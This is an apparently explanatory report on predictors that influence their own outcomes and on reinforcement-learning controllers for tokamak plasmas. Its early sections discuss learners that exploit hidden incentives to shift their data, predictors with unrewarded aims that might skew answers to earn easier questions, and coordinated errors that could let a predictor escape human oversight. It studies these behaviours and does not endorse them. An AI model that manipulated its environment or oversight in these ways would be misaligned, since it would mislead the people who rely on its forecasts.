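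Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to the stable forecast if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that update a model continually as data come in. In the long run, a method's average error must be no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same data.

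None of this is a search for influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the forecast with the highest performative risk. A process that selected for a predictable world would be unlikely to settle there. Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together, so influence can add little accuracy. But how close they are varies, and the grid example doesn't meet those conditions because the load jumps when the forecast crosses 45.

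Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed by experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that selection is different. They gave a learner two numbers to predict at every step, both random with an average of zero, so the best forecast of each is zero. But if the forecast of the first exceeds 0.5, the second loses all its variance at the next step. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the first adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next step easier.

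Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts parameters a little at a time to reduce the current error, almost never took advantage of this. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often exaggerated, even though the measure of error had not changed. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning method would not pick up the behaviour. By these definitions, the incentive was present under both training methods but hidden until population-based training revealed it.

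The learners needed no foresight for this, since the effect appeared even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is partly because a learner that exaggerates now probably also did so a moment ago, so its task is already easier when it is judged.

A second test supports this explanation. An agent played a game against its own previous move, in which cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately and gained it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the agent's horizon to a single step, so it should never have cooperated. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. These runs involved no population of learners and no selection between them. Setting a short horizon is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

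The tests are tiny, and the researchers deliberately built in an incentive to influence the environment. They also simulated a news recommender scored by how well it predicted users' clicks. Population-based training made users' interests drift further here too, but only among learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Less accurate learners caused less drift than those trained without selection. This suggests that the problem could grow as predictors improve. One remedy moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any influence. It largely worked in the two small tests but failed in the recommender.

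### A predictor with aims of its own

A network might acquire an aim that training never rewarded, as long as the aim did not lower its score. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, explain why fixed records cannot rule this out. None of the records includes a case where the predictor's answer changed the outcome, so they do not determine what it will do once its answers do.

Several rules would fit the records equally well. A predictor might report its honest estimates, or whatever will score best. Suppose one self-confirming forecast gives an event a probability of 80 per cent and another gives it 30 per cent. Reporting honest estimates gives no reason to choose between them, but maximising the score favours 80 per cent, where the expected squared error is 0.16 rather than 0.21. A third rule is to maximise total accuracy over all the questions the predictor will ever receive.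 A predictor following this rule would have a reason to give answers that lead people to ask it many more easy questions, even if this made its current answers less accurate.

Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting is the more likely result because it is simpler. All of these rules require estimating the probabilities, and working out how to exploit the rules is an extra calculation that training never rewards. They also think a predictor will more likely than not treat each question separately, but they stress that nothing in the training encourages this and that nobody has a method to guarantee it.

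Bengio and colleagues answer the objection with an argument from rarity. Their predictor would work behind a guardrail, a check that uses the predictor's own estimates of harm to decide whether to withhold an answer. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind this check, its answers raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit. They consider only harms that take many coordinated steps, such as escaping human oversight. To bring one about, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in a consistent pattern. They then prove that, at every stage of training,

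probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

At each level of training loss, some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors with about that loss is dangerous. R is the highest such fraction at any level. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction at any one level.

The proof begins with each level of loss, where the dangerous fraction after training is at most C times what it was at random initialisation, and so at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the levels, so it obeys the same limit. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The limit depends on both C and R, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly.

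To show why R should be small, they imagine the predictor as the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming 100 users might take 100 misjudged replies to each, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The figure is only their illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

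The objection is still strongest against the assumption that the errors are independent, because all of a neural network's outputs come from the same parameters. A single internal feature that lowers the estimated harm of manipulative replies could produce all 10,000 errors together. R would then depend on how common that feature is, which might be one in a million or one in ten. The paper's appendix contains a similar concession, that dangerous predictors stop being rare if the harmful errors align with changes to the network that barely affect its loss.

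The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. Such training does not directly select for dangerous predictors, but it could still favour them by accident. For example, networks that reach a given accuracy through some kind of internal planning may be both easier to find in training and more likely to have aims of their own. Bengio and colleagues argue that such accidents will be limited, but the theorem assumes this.

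The two sides disagree about how networks generalise. The objection holds only if hidden aims are a common enough by-product of accuracy that one shared cause can coordinate many errors. The reply depends on the errors being mostly separate, so that coordinating them takes a coincidence or a reward. Researchers could test the reply by training many predictors to a similar loss and searching them for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the reply's claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

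The objection is much weaker when applied to a weather model. Data on winds, temperatures, clouds and rain contain almost no information about the people who read the forecasts, so an aim involving those readers could hardly form. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose learns from what people have written and has to forecast human behaviour to be useful, so the argument from rarity matters far more for it than for a physics predictor.

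The guarantee is also explicitly limited to dangers that come from within a single predictor. It excludes people who misuse honest answers, groups of predictors that interact, and agents that engineers build on top of the predictor. Such an agent could combine a perfectly honest predictor with a planner, a program that tries out possible actions on the predictor and carries out whichever has the best forecast result.

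## How reward-trained controllers of fusion plasma work

A planner runs its predictor each time it chooses an action. Reinforcement learning can do this computation during training, so that the trained policy only has to respond to each measurement. Researchers trained the coil policy on TCV this way in 2022 and have since applied the method to several other fusion machines.

Degrave and colleagues describe their controller as the first use of reinforcement learning for feedback control on a tokamak. The South Korean tokamak KSTAR had already run commands computed by reinforcement learning, but those commands formed a fixed schedule.

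Engineers normally control a tokamak's magnets with several separate programs. They calculate in advance the coil currents that should produce the desired plasma, then add feedback controllers for its vertical position, radial position and total current. Another loop usually estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and corrects it. Engineers have to redo much of this work whenever they want a different plasma. On the TCV tokamak, a single neural network replaced all of these programs after a conventional controller had formed the plasma.

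### Training the TCV policy

Researchers train the policy in a simulator to avoid running an untrained one on a real tokamak. Sina's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器* (2026), an article on testing plasma controllers without the machine, explains that experiments are expensive, machine time is scarce and safety is at stake.

TCV's simulator takes the coil voltages and calculates the currents in the coils and in the metal of the vessel. It then finds the plasma shape for which the magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure, and computes what each sensor would read. It uses two numbers, one for the pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates in the centre, instead of modelling how heat and electric current spread through the plasma.

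Degrave and colleagues drew both numbers and the plasma's electrical resistance at random for each simulated run, using ranges taken from past experiments. The policy never received the values, so training favoured responses that worked across the whole of those ranges. The simulator also included sensor noise, delays and imperfect power supplies.

Every 0.1 milliseconds, the policy receives the engineers' targets, along with readings of the magnetic flux from 34 loops, the local magnetic field from 38 probes, and the currents in 19 coils. No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so the policy has to infer whatever shape information it needs from these readings.

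The reward depends on how well the simulated plasma matches the targets, which may include its total current, its position and 32 points on its boundary. A formula converts each mismatch into a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores in a way that favours improving the worst one.

Termination rules end an episode early and give a large negative reward when, for example, a coil current exceeds its limit. Degrave and colleagues also used rewards and termination rules to steer the policy away from conditions that the simulator represents poorly. For example, some of TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when a current changes direction. The researchers penalized currents near zero in the reward, and the trained policy raised the voltage whenever it reversed a current, which avoided the problem on the real machine.

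The training algorithm adjusts two networks. The policy, also called the actor, chooses commands. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow each command. The algorithm uses results from a simulator to correct the critic's estimates, and shifts the policy towards commands with higher estimates. Random variation in the commands ensures that the policy tries new ones. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days.

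Future rewards count for less than immediate ones. With TCV's discount factor of 0.99, a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99ⁿ. These weights sum to 100, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds at TCV's control rate.

Only the policy runs on the machine. It must produce its voltages within 50 microseconds, so it is much smaller than the critic and has no memory. The researchers removed its random variation, froze its parameters and connected it to TCV. Over 0.9 seconds of the first demonstration, the typical error was 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in its current, which reached 150 kA. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

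In one case the researchers rewarded only the plasma's position and current, not its shape. The policy produced a rounder plasma, which is vertically stable, making its position and current easier to hold.

None of this guarantees that a policy will keep the plasma stable. Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic cut-off for machines that cannot tolerate a sudden loss of plasma.

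### DIII-D and other machines

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought the method to DIII-D. Their policy takes raw signals from magnetic sensors and sends commands for 18 coils every 0.25 milliseconds. Its training differed from TCV's mainly in using a simulator that also models how heat spreads, and in giving the critic the exact sensor values and the plasma's true boundary. A policy could not have this information on the real machine, but training was about twice as fast when the critic had it.

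On DIII-D, a policy trained on episodes of no more than one second controlled the plasma for three seconds. The heating in that shot was stronger than in the reference case for training. The policy kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall, partly because the policy drove 15 per cent less total current through the coils. The researchers then changed how the simulator treated temperature and density. New policies trained in the revised simulator held the shape to within 1.5 centimetres, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position.

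Each of those policies held the plasma in one shape and needed all its sensors. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 120 shapes from past shots, switching the target shape every quarter of a second. They also disabled about 30 per cent of the magnetic sensors at random in each episode. The policy then followed moving targets on DIII-D, where 33 of the 114 sensors were out of use.

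In a separate simulator, the conventional controller was still more accurate than the policy. For one target, its average shape error was 1.9 centimetres, against 4.5 for the policy. For the same target, the policy misplaced one feature of the plasma's boundary by 1.0 and 2.8 centimetres in two simulators but by 6.9 on the machine. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that the larger error on the machine came from a constant offset in the real sensor readings, which the conventional software had been calibrated to compensate for.

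They also trained the network to output an estimate of how far the plasma boundary was from its target. On recorded DIII-D shots, a single linear layer attached to the network's last internal layer reconstructed the boundary with an average error of 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres. So this policy contains an estimator, much as the controller of the small linear system contained a Kalman filter, although this policy was explicitly trained in part to estimate.

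A much cruder simulator can be enough for a simpler task. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, modelled the plasma of a Chinese machine as a ring of current that can move but not change shape. Training took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. The policy then controlled the real plasma for 650 milliseconds. Its average error in radial position was 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.6 for the conventional controller. The two controllers had about the same average error in current.

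The reward covered only the plasma's current and position, and the policy reduced the current in two pairs of shaping coils to almost zero. Guo and colleagues also warn that the way the policy divided the work among the other coils may reduce the margin against vertical instability, which the reward did not include, in more demanding plasmas.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists two more Chinese machines, EAST and HL-3, where researchers have applied reinforcement learning to magnetic control. The list mixes simulated and real demonstrations. The paper also cites the use of reinforcement learning on DIII-D to avoid tearing modes.

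The simulator can itself be learned from data. Sina describes one that researchers in Hong Kong and at Carnegie Mellon University trained on about 18,000 past DIII-D shots. Its 25 networks predict the plasma's next state from its present state and the commands. The researchers used this predictor to train and test their controllers.

### Starting up a plasma on EAST

Most of these policies take over a plasma that already has roughly the right shape. Adishchev and colleagues trained one to control a plasma during start-up, but have tested it only in simulation. They intend it as a design tool. An engineer would specify how the current, density and shape should develop, and the policy would find commands that achieve this in the simulator, without anyone tuning a controller for each new plan.

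An episode begins a few tens of milliseconds after the plasma forms. At that point the plasma has a circular cross-section with a radius of 20 centimetres, carries a current of 41 kA and touches the inner wall. By the end it should be taller, carry 200 to 350 kA and have two x-points, one above and one below, where its boundary crosses itself in an X. Physicists call a plasma that touches the wall "limited" and one with this kind of boundary "diverted", because the magnetic field diverts escaping particles to a part of the vessel built to receive them.

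Every millisecond for 1.2 seconds, the policy receives 109 numbers, including the targets, the coil currents, the plasma's density and temperature, and the positions of its boundary and x-points. Nine of the policy's ten command channels change coil currents, and the tenth changes the gas supply. A conventional controller handles the fast vertical corrections.

The reward again starts with a score for each quantity:

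r = 1 / (1 + (d/m)²)

Here d is the error, and m is the error at which the score falls to one half. For the plasma current, m is 50 kA, so an error of 10 kA scores 0.96. Other scores fall as the coils approach their limits. The combined score is an average that weights each score r in proportion to e^(−5r), so low scores count most.

If three scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their plain average is 0.70, but the combined score is 0.35. Raising the worst score to 0.4 lifts the combined score to 0.47. Raising one of the 0.9 scores to 1 instead lowers the combined score slightly, because more of the weight then falls on the worst score. The policy therefore can't make up for one badly missed target by meeting the others more exactly.

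An episode ends early if, for example, the current is more than 50 kA off target, a boundary point is more than 20 centimetres off target, or a diverted plasma touches the wall. The policy then loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining time.

With these rules alone, a policy could score well by holding the small plasma against the wall and never attempting the transition. Adishchev and colleagues therefore add 1 to the reward at every step of the second phase, which begins once the simulator has recorded ten steps with a diverted plasma carrying more than 100 kA. Since the combined score is between 0 and 1, even a poor step after the transition earns more than a perfect step before it.

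The discount factor is 0.99, as on TCV, but each step lasts ten times as long, so the effective horizon is 100 milliseconds. The coils can act within that time, but gas takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to change the density, so some of its effects arrive too late to influence training much.

The training algorithm is another actor-critic method. Its critic outputs 75 estimates of future reward rather than one, and the algorithm discards the three highest because critics tend to overestimate. A policy trained on inflated estimates would favour commands that only seem good.

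Adishchev and colleagues tested the trained policy on 1,024 combinations of targets, spread evenly over the range it had trained on. In every test the targets reached their final values at 0.6 seconds.

| Target current | Scenarios | Formed a diverted plasma | Held it for at least 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 84% | 74% |
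| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 1,024 | 86% | 67% | 58% |

Most failures involved a high current in a narrow plasma. The researchers fitted a line that roughly separates success from failure. It puts the minimum radius at about 24 centimetres, the smallest tested, for a plasma at 300 kA, and at about 34 centimetres for one at 350 kA. The researchers believe many of the failed targets are impossible without external heating. The test can't confirm this, because a poorly trained policy would fail in the same way as a good one given an impossible target.

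Even the successful runs are less precise than a conventional controller could make them. In some, the current settles about 10 kA from its target and the x-points about 8 centimetres from theirs. Adishchev and colleagues consider this good enough for designing experiments but not for running them.

### The early departure from the shape targets

The targets for the plasma's shape change linearly over time, but the policy does not follow them. In three runs that Adishchev and colleagues examined closely, it formed both x-points after 0.20 to 0.21 seconds, whatever the final targets were. By then the plasma was 1.8 times as tall as it was wide, while the linear schedule would have put that ratio at about 1.3.

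A rough calculation shows why the reward makes this worthwhile. Suppose that good tracking earns 0.9 per step before the transition and 1.9 after it, and that the episode continues indefinitely:

| Behaviour | Discounted total reward |
|---|---|
| Never attempt the transition | 90 |
| Track well for 400 steps, then make the transition | 92 |
| Let the score fall to 0.5 for 50 steps, then make the transition | 135 |

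With a horizon of 100 milliseconds, a bonus that starts 400 milliseconds from now is worth very little. The policy therefore gets much more reward by making the transition soon, even though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

Adishchev and colleagues designed the bonus to permit a short deviation in shape and position for a higher reward some dozens of steps later. They argue that the plasma takes this particular shape because the policy is optimising the smoothness of the transition and the stability of the plasma, which may require a special shape. The two explanations are compatible, since the bonus could make a deviation worthwhile while the physics determines its form. Almost every version of the policy behaved this way across different training settings and random starting points, so the behaviour is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Training a policy without the bonus, or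 with a smaller one, would show how much of the deviation the bonus causes.

The departure is an intermediate step that lowers the reward at first but raises it later. Nobody programmed the policy to stretch the plasma early; it learned to do so in training because this raised the total reward. In the terms of the influence diagrams, the chain runs from the early commands to the plasma's shape, then to the transition, then to the bonus.

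It is also a step within a narrow task. The engineers built the controller to change the plasma's shape, they expected some deviation, and the termination rules cap it at 20 centimetres. The policy has no planner and does not work out the trade-off during the run by comparing possible futures. That comparison happened during training, through the critic's estimates, and the policy's parameters reflect the result.

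### What the policies can observe, command and remember

| Controller | Observes | Commands | Remembers | Simulation leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, Degrave and colleagues | 72 magnetic sensors, coil currents, targets | 19 coil voltages every 0.1 ms | Nothing | How heat and current spread |
| DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues | Up to 94 magnetic sensors, coil currents | 18 coil commands every 0.25 ms | Nothing | Details of external heating |
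| EXL-50U, Guo and colleagues | Errors in current, radial position and vertical position | 6 voltages every 1 ms | Nothing | Changes of shape, x-points, instabilities inside the plasma, impurities, external heating |
| EAST, Adishchev and colleagues | 109 values, including shape, density, temperature and targets | 9 changes of coil current and 1 of gas supply every 1 ms | Only how some values changed since the last step | The plasma's formation, external heating |

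In all four simulators, the plasma is the same all the way round the ring, so they can't represent tearing modes, which vary around it. The simulators also contain no operators, other computers or off switch, so influencing any of these could not have raised a policy's reward in training.

What the simulator omits can matter on the real machine. Guo and colleagues found that their policy could not fully sustain a diverted plasma, which has x-points that the rigid-ring simulator does not model.

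A policy that sees only the present measurements can't tell that a small error has persisted for half a second. Degrave and colleagues saw constant errors of this kind on TCV. They suggest giving the policy a memory, but warn that it might then adapt too closely to the simulator's quirks. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a minimal memory, the sum of past errors. In simulation, a time-weighted measure of the tracking error fell by 78 per cent.

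On the real machine, Xing and colleagues' policies held the plasma's vertical position steady in more than ten shots. In the seven shots analysed in detail, the error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to the conventional controller's, and the policy used lower voltages. In one of these shots, the policy was still controlling the plasma while the plasma's current ramped down. The plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew, because the policy was frozen and did not adapt as the plasma's behaviour changed. The researchers propose either designing policies that tolerate such changes or re-estimating the plasma's properties during or between shots and adapting the controller to them.

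## How a predictor becomes a controller

Most of the policies above trained in simulators that physicists wrote from equations. Engineers can also build a controller from a predictor learned from recorded data. They can attach a hand-written rule to its forecasts, use it in a planner that compares possible actions, or use reinforcement learning to train a policy on it instead of on the real machine. Researchers have tried all three on DIII-D.

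### PACMAN

PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) is the software that connected the tearing-mode network to DIII-D's microwave heaters. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes its four blocks, which run one after another every 2 to 50 milliseconds, depending on the experiment:

1. The input block gathers the latest measurements and checks them for faults, such as a temperature below zero or a reading that is too old.
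2. The model block runs the neural networks, most of which estimate something about the plasma.
3. The controller block turns those estimates into requests, such as more beam power.
4. The output block checks the requests for conflicts, applies fixed limits and passes the results to lower-level programs that operate the hardware.

Data flow only forwards, and separate models cannot exchange data. This keeps a predictor apart from the rule that acts on its predictions, so the team can replace either one. Rothstein told SciTechDaily that building the framework and installing the first model took months, but that installing the second took a couple of days.

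The team reports five experiments:

| Purpose | What the network outputs | How this becomes a command |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid tearing modes | Probability of a tearing mode | A threshold rule re-aims the microwave heaters |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Probability of a burst | A program outside PACMAN decides |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Likelihood that each kind of wave is present | Beam power changes in proportion to the distance from a target |
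| Control density and rotation | A compressed description of the plasma | A planner computes heating, torque and gas flow |
| Control pressure and heat barriers | Heating powers | Software converts them into settings for individual beams |

The burst predictor informs a program that commands an actuator, but does not command any itself. It runs every 2 milliseconds and typically gives about 100 milliseconds of warning. Operators can replace the network's probability with a made-up one to check how the program responds.

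In the last experiment, the model block contains a policy instead of a predictor. Researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator to follow a target pressure and to create layers inside the plasma that hold heat in. One network monitors those layers and selects one of three others, which sets the heating powers. The controller block only translates the policy's output, so the model block makes the decisions, despite the blocks' names.

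PACMAN's output block forces every command into a fixed range before sending it. The block has limits for gas-valve voltages, beam and microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in certain coils. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, the block sends neither and alerts the operators. A controller issues no command if an input it needs is faulty.

The team warns that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". In the one-line system from earlier, a deviation grows about sixfold if the controller stops for ten steps. The team suggests that future versions could respond to faults with a planned shutdown of the plasma.

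### Acting on a forecast by rule

The tearing-mode controller is the threshold rule from the start of the report. It re-aims one heater when the predicted probability of a tearing mode passes 10 per cent, and a second when it passes 20 per cent. A filter first smooths the probability so that one bad measurement does not re-aim a heater.

Physicists supplied the knowledge of what the heaters will do, so the network does not have to predict it. They knew that the microwaves drive a current in the layer, which makes up for current that a tearing mode takes away. They also supplied the goal, so someone who wanted to study tearing modes could keep the network and write a rule that encouraged them.

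Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that, in tests on past shots, the network gave an unstable case a higher probability than a stable one about 85 per cent of the time. In the DIII-D experiment, its predictions were right in nine of eleven shots. Both errors came at a lower plasma current, where other instabilities that the network could not account for set off the tearing modes. Magnetic signals might have revealed these instabilities, but the researchers had used those signals to label the training data and left them out of the inputs to keep the network from relying on them too heavily.

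A rule can also scale its response to the size of an error. For the waves driven by fast particles, PACMAN changes the beam power by

K × (target − estimate)

where K is a number that the operators tune. If the estimate is above the target, the power falls.

Rules like this depend on a command always pushing in the same direction. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that lowering the beam power sometimes raises the risk of tearing. A rule that always lowers it could make the plasma less stable.

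### Planning with a predictor

A planner can deal with such cases because it compares the forecast results of different commands, provided that its predictor takes commands as an input. The usual method is model predictive control, which repeats these steps:

1. Measure the present state.
2. Propose sequences of commands.
3. Use the predictor to forecast the result of each sequence.
4. Score the forecasts against the goal and choose the best sequence.
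5. Carry out only the first command, then return to step 1.

Measuring and planning again after every command closes the loop.

In the one-line system, a planner that counts the costs of two steps would send −0.6x every time, at a long-run cost of 2.13 per step. A planner that counts four steps would send −0.79x, and its long-run cost would be very close to the minimum of 1.95. Neither planner needs training on rewards, because the model, the cost and the search determine its commands.

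PACMAN's controller for density and rotation works this way, but it compresses the data first so that it runs fast enough. A neural network reduces the plasma's measured profiles, each a list of values at 33 points, to about ten numbers whose changes a linear model can predict. It reduces the target profiles in the same way. An optimiser then finds the beam power, torque, microwave power and gas flow that bring the plasma's numbers closest to the target numbers within the hardware limits. Compression takes 4 milliseconds and optimisation up to 10, so the controller can issue new commands every 20 milliseconds.

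Robots can plan with a predictor that learned mostly from video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in hidden parts of each clip, predicting a numerical summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. This network had no input for actions, so a planner could not have used it to compare actions. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated remotely. The second network uses the current summary, the arm's position and a proposed movement to predict the summary of the next video frame, a quarter of a second later.

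A person sets a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner draws 800 possible movements at random and predicts the summary that would follow each one. It measures how far each prediction is from the summary of the photograph, then draws new movements similar to the best ones. After ten rounds of this search, called the cross-entropy method, the arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

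Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, an imitation-trained controller that they had adapted using the same collection of robot recordings:

| Task | Planner with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
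| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner had no reward and no training on these tasks. A new photograph changes the robot's goal without changing any of the predictor's parameters.

However, people did much of the long-range planning. For picking up and placing an object, they supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, because the planner looked only one movement ahead. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, and limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger movements.

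### Training a policy inside a predictor

A 16-second search would be too slow to control a plasma. Seo and colleagues avoided searching during the shot by training a policy in advance, in an environment simulated by a learned predictor. They had trained the predictor on past DIII-D shots. Given the plasma's profiles, its shape and the beam power, it estimates the plasma's pressure and "tearability" 25 milliseconds ahead. Tearability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a tearing mode is.

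In each round of training, the policy received the profiles of a plasma from a past shot. It chose the total beam power and how triangular the top of the plasma should be, and the predictor estimated the result. The reward was

R = β if T < k

R = k − T otherwise

where β is the pressure on a standard scale, T is the tearability and k is a threshold. With k at 0.5, a plasma with a β of 2.3 earns 2.3 if T is 0.4 but −0.1 if T is 0.6. The policy therefore has more to gain from keeping T below the threshold than from a little extra pressure.

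In a comparison shot, a conventional controller held β at 2.3 until a large tearing mode appeared at 2.6 seconds, and the plasma was lost half a second later. Policies trained with k = 0.5 and k = 0.7 each kept a plasma going until the planned end of the main phase.

The policy trained with k at 0.2 lost the plasma. It kept the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds into the shot, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The predictor could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the plasma was lost, and the policy commanded a further cut in beam power that might have saved it. But the power was already at a lower limit, which operators had set to stop the plasma from falling into a state that holds heat less well. The researchers had not included this limit in training. The reward may also have contributed, because it counted only the next 25 milliseconds and so did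 little to favor keeping some power in reserve.

Seo and colleagues report that the estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5 throughout the shot with that threshold. The estimate came from the same predictor used to train the policy, so it is weak evidence that the plasma was safe. The survival of the plasmas is better evidence. Before the policy took over, all but one of the day's shots had disrupted. Afterwards, the only two that disrupted were the shot with the threshold of 0.2 and one that lost control of its plasma current for unrelated reasons.

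Several of these researchers later built the tearing-mode network in PACMAN, which gives a longer warning and leaves the response to a simple rule. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) uses a learned model to choose a schedule of microwave heating before the shot begins. In a May 2026 talk, *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein reported reliable predictions more than 500 milliseconds ahead and methods that still work when hardware fails. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) applies the practice-environment approach to a Chinese machine. The approach is attractive mainly because a model learned from past shots can run much faster than one that solves the physical equations.

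### What passive records leave out

To choose a command, a system must predict what would happen if it sent that command. Past records show what happened when operators sent it, and they usually had a reason for doing so. Statisticians write the distribution of an outcome y as P(y | do(u)) in the first case and P(y | u) in the second, where u is the command.

The one-line system shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that an old controller always sent −0.79x, and that engineers fit a predictor to its records. These three models fit equally well:

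| Model of the next deviation | Forecast for x = 2, u = −1.58 | Forecast for x = 2, u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x + u (correct) | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| 0.41x | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| −0.52u | 0.82 | 0 |

More records of the same kind would not help, because the old controller never sent any other command when x was 2. All three models forecast very well while the old controller is running. But a planner using either of the wrong models would send no commands at all. Under 0.41x, commands take effort and achieve nothing. Under −0.52u, the deviation disappears if the planner sends no command. In reality, without commands, the deviation would grow by a fifth at every step.

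If the old controller had sometimes sent other commands in the same state, the records would have ruled out both wrong models. This is the probing Feldbaum described. Varied commands are not enough, though, if operators chose them in response to something nobody recorded. If they lowered the beam power whenever they noticed an unrecorded sign of trouble, low power would often come before an instability in the data, and a model could wrongly predict that lowering the power causes instability.

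A model can forecast well without any information about commands. Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained a second version of their tearing-mode network on the plasma's profiles alone, leaving out heating power and several other inputs that made the results hard to interpret. Its score fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But a planner could not use this version to choose heating power, because it would give the same forecast for every choice.

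Successful control can also distort later records. When PACMAN is running, the heaters will prevent some tearing modes that would otherwise have developed. A network retrained on those shots might learn that such plasmas are safe, unless its inputs include where the heaters were aimed.

Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, tested how well forecast accuracy carries over to control. They used a physics simulator of the EXL-50U tokamak in place of the real machine and recorded the runs of a single controller, adding random variation to its commands. In some sets of records they also varied the plasma's physical properties, the target current or both. They trained predictors on each set, trained policies inside the predictors, then tested the policies in the physics simulator:

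| What varied in the records | Forecast error across all conditions | Test runs completed | Average share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.83 | 67% | 88.5% |
| Physical properties | 0.71 | 83% | 99.0% |
| Target current | 0.65 | 83% | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.38 | 83% | 90.5% |

In Shi and colleagues' tests, low forecast error did not guarantee the best control. On average, the policy from the most accurate predictor did not last as long as the policies from two less accurate ones. The ranking could be chance, because the tests covered one policy of each kind in only six conditions.

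More data did not always help either. When neither property varied, ten times as many records cut the error under familiar conditions from 0.35 to 0.14 but raised it under unfamiliar ones from 0.96 to 1.06. Shi and colleagues also show an earlier shot in which the plasma drifted after a learned controller took over from a conventional one, although control in the learned model had stayed within tolerance.

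Weather models cannot learn an operator's habits as if they were physics, because nobody was steering the weather in their training data. Researchers can test them by adding artificial disturbances. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) reports four such experiments, all unlike anything in the training data, on a learned global model called Pangu-Weather. Steady heating in the tropics produced the nearby wind pattern that theory predicts, as well as waves that spread towards the poles. A local disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms and fronts.

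*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) describes a different test, in which researchers repeatedly corrected several learned models with real pressure readings and let them forecast onwards from each correction. All the purely learned models became unstable within four weeks, as noise at the smallest scales grew until the forecasts broke down. Repeated correction tests what a controller needs from a model more closely than a single disturbance does, because errors in the response to one correction carry over into the next forecast.

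*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a tougher test of FuXi, another learned weather model. Researchers find the small initial disturbance that grows fastest in FuXi, then put it into a physics-based model and compare its growth there. If the disturbance grew only in FuXi, that growth would be a product of FuXi's errors.

### When the search finds the model's errors

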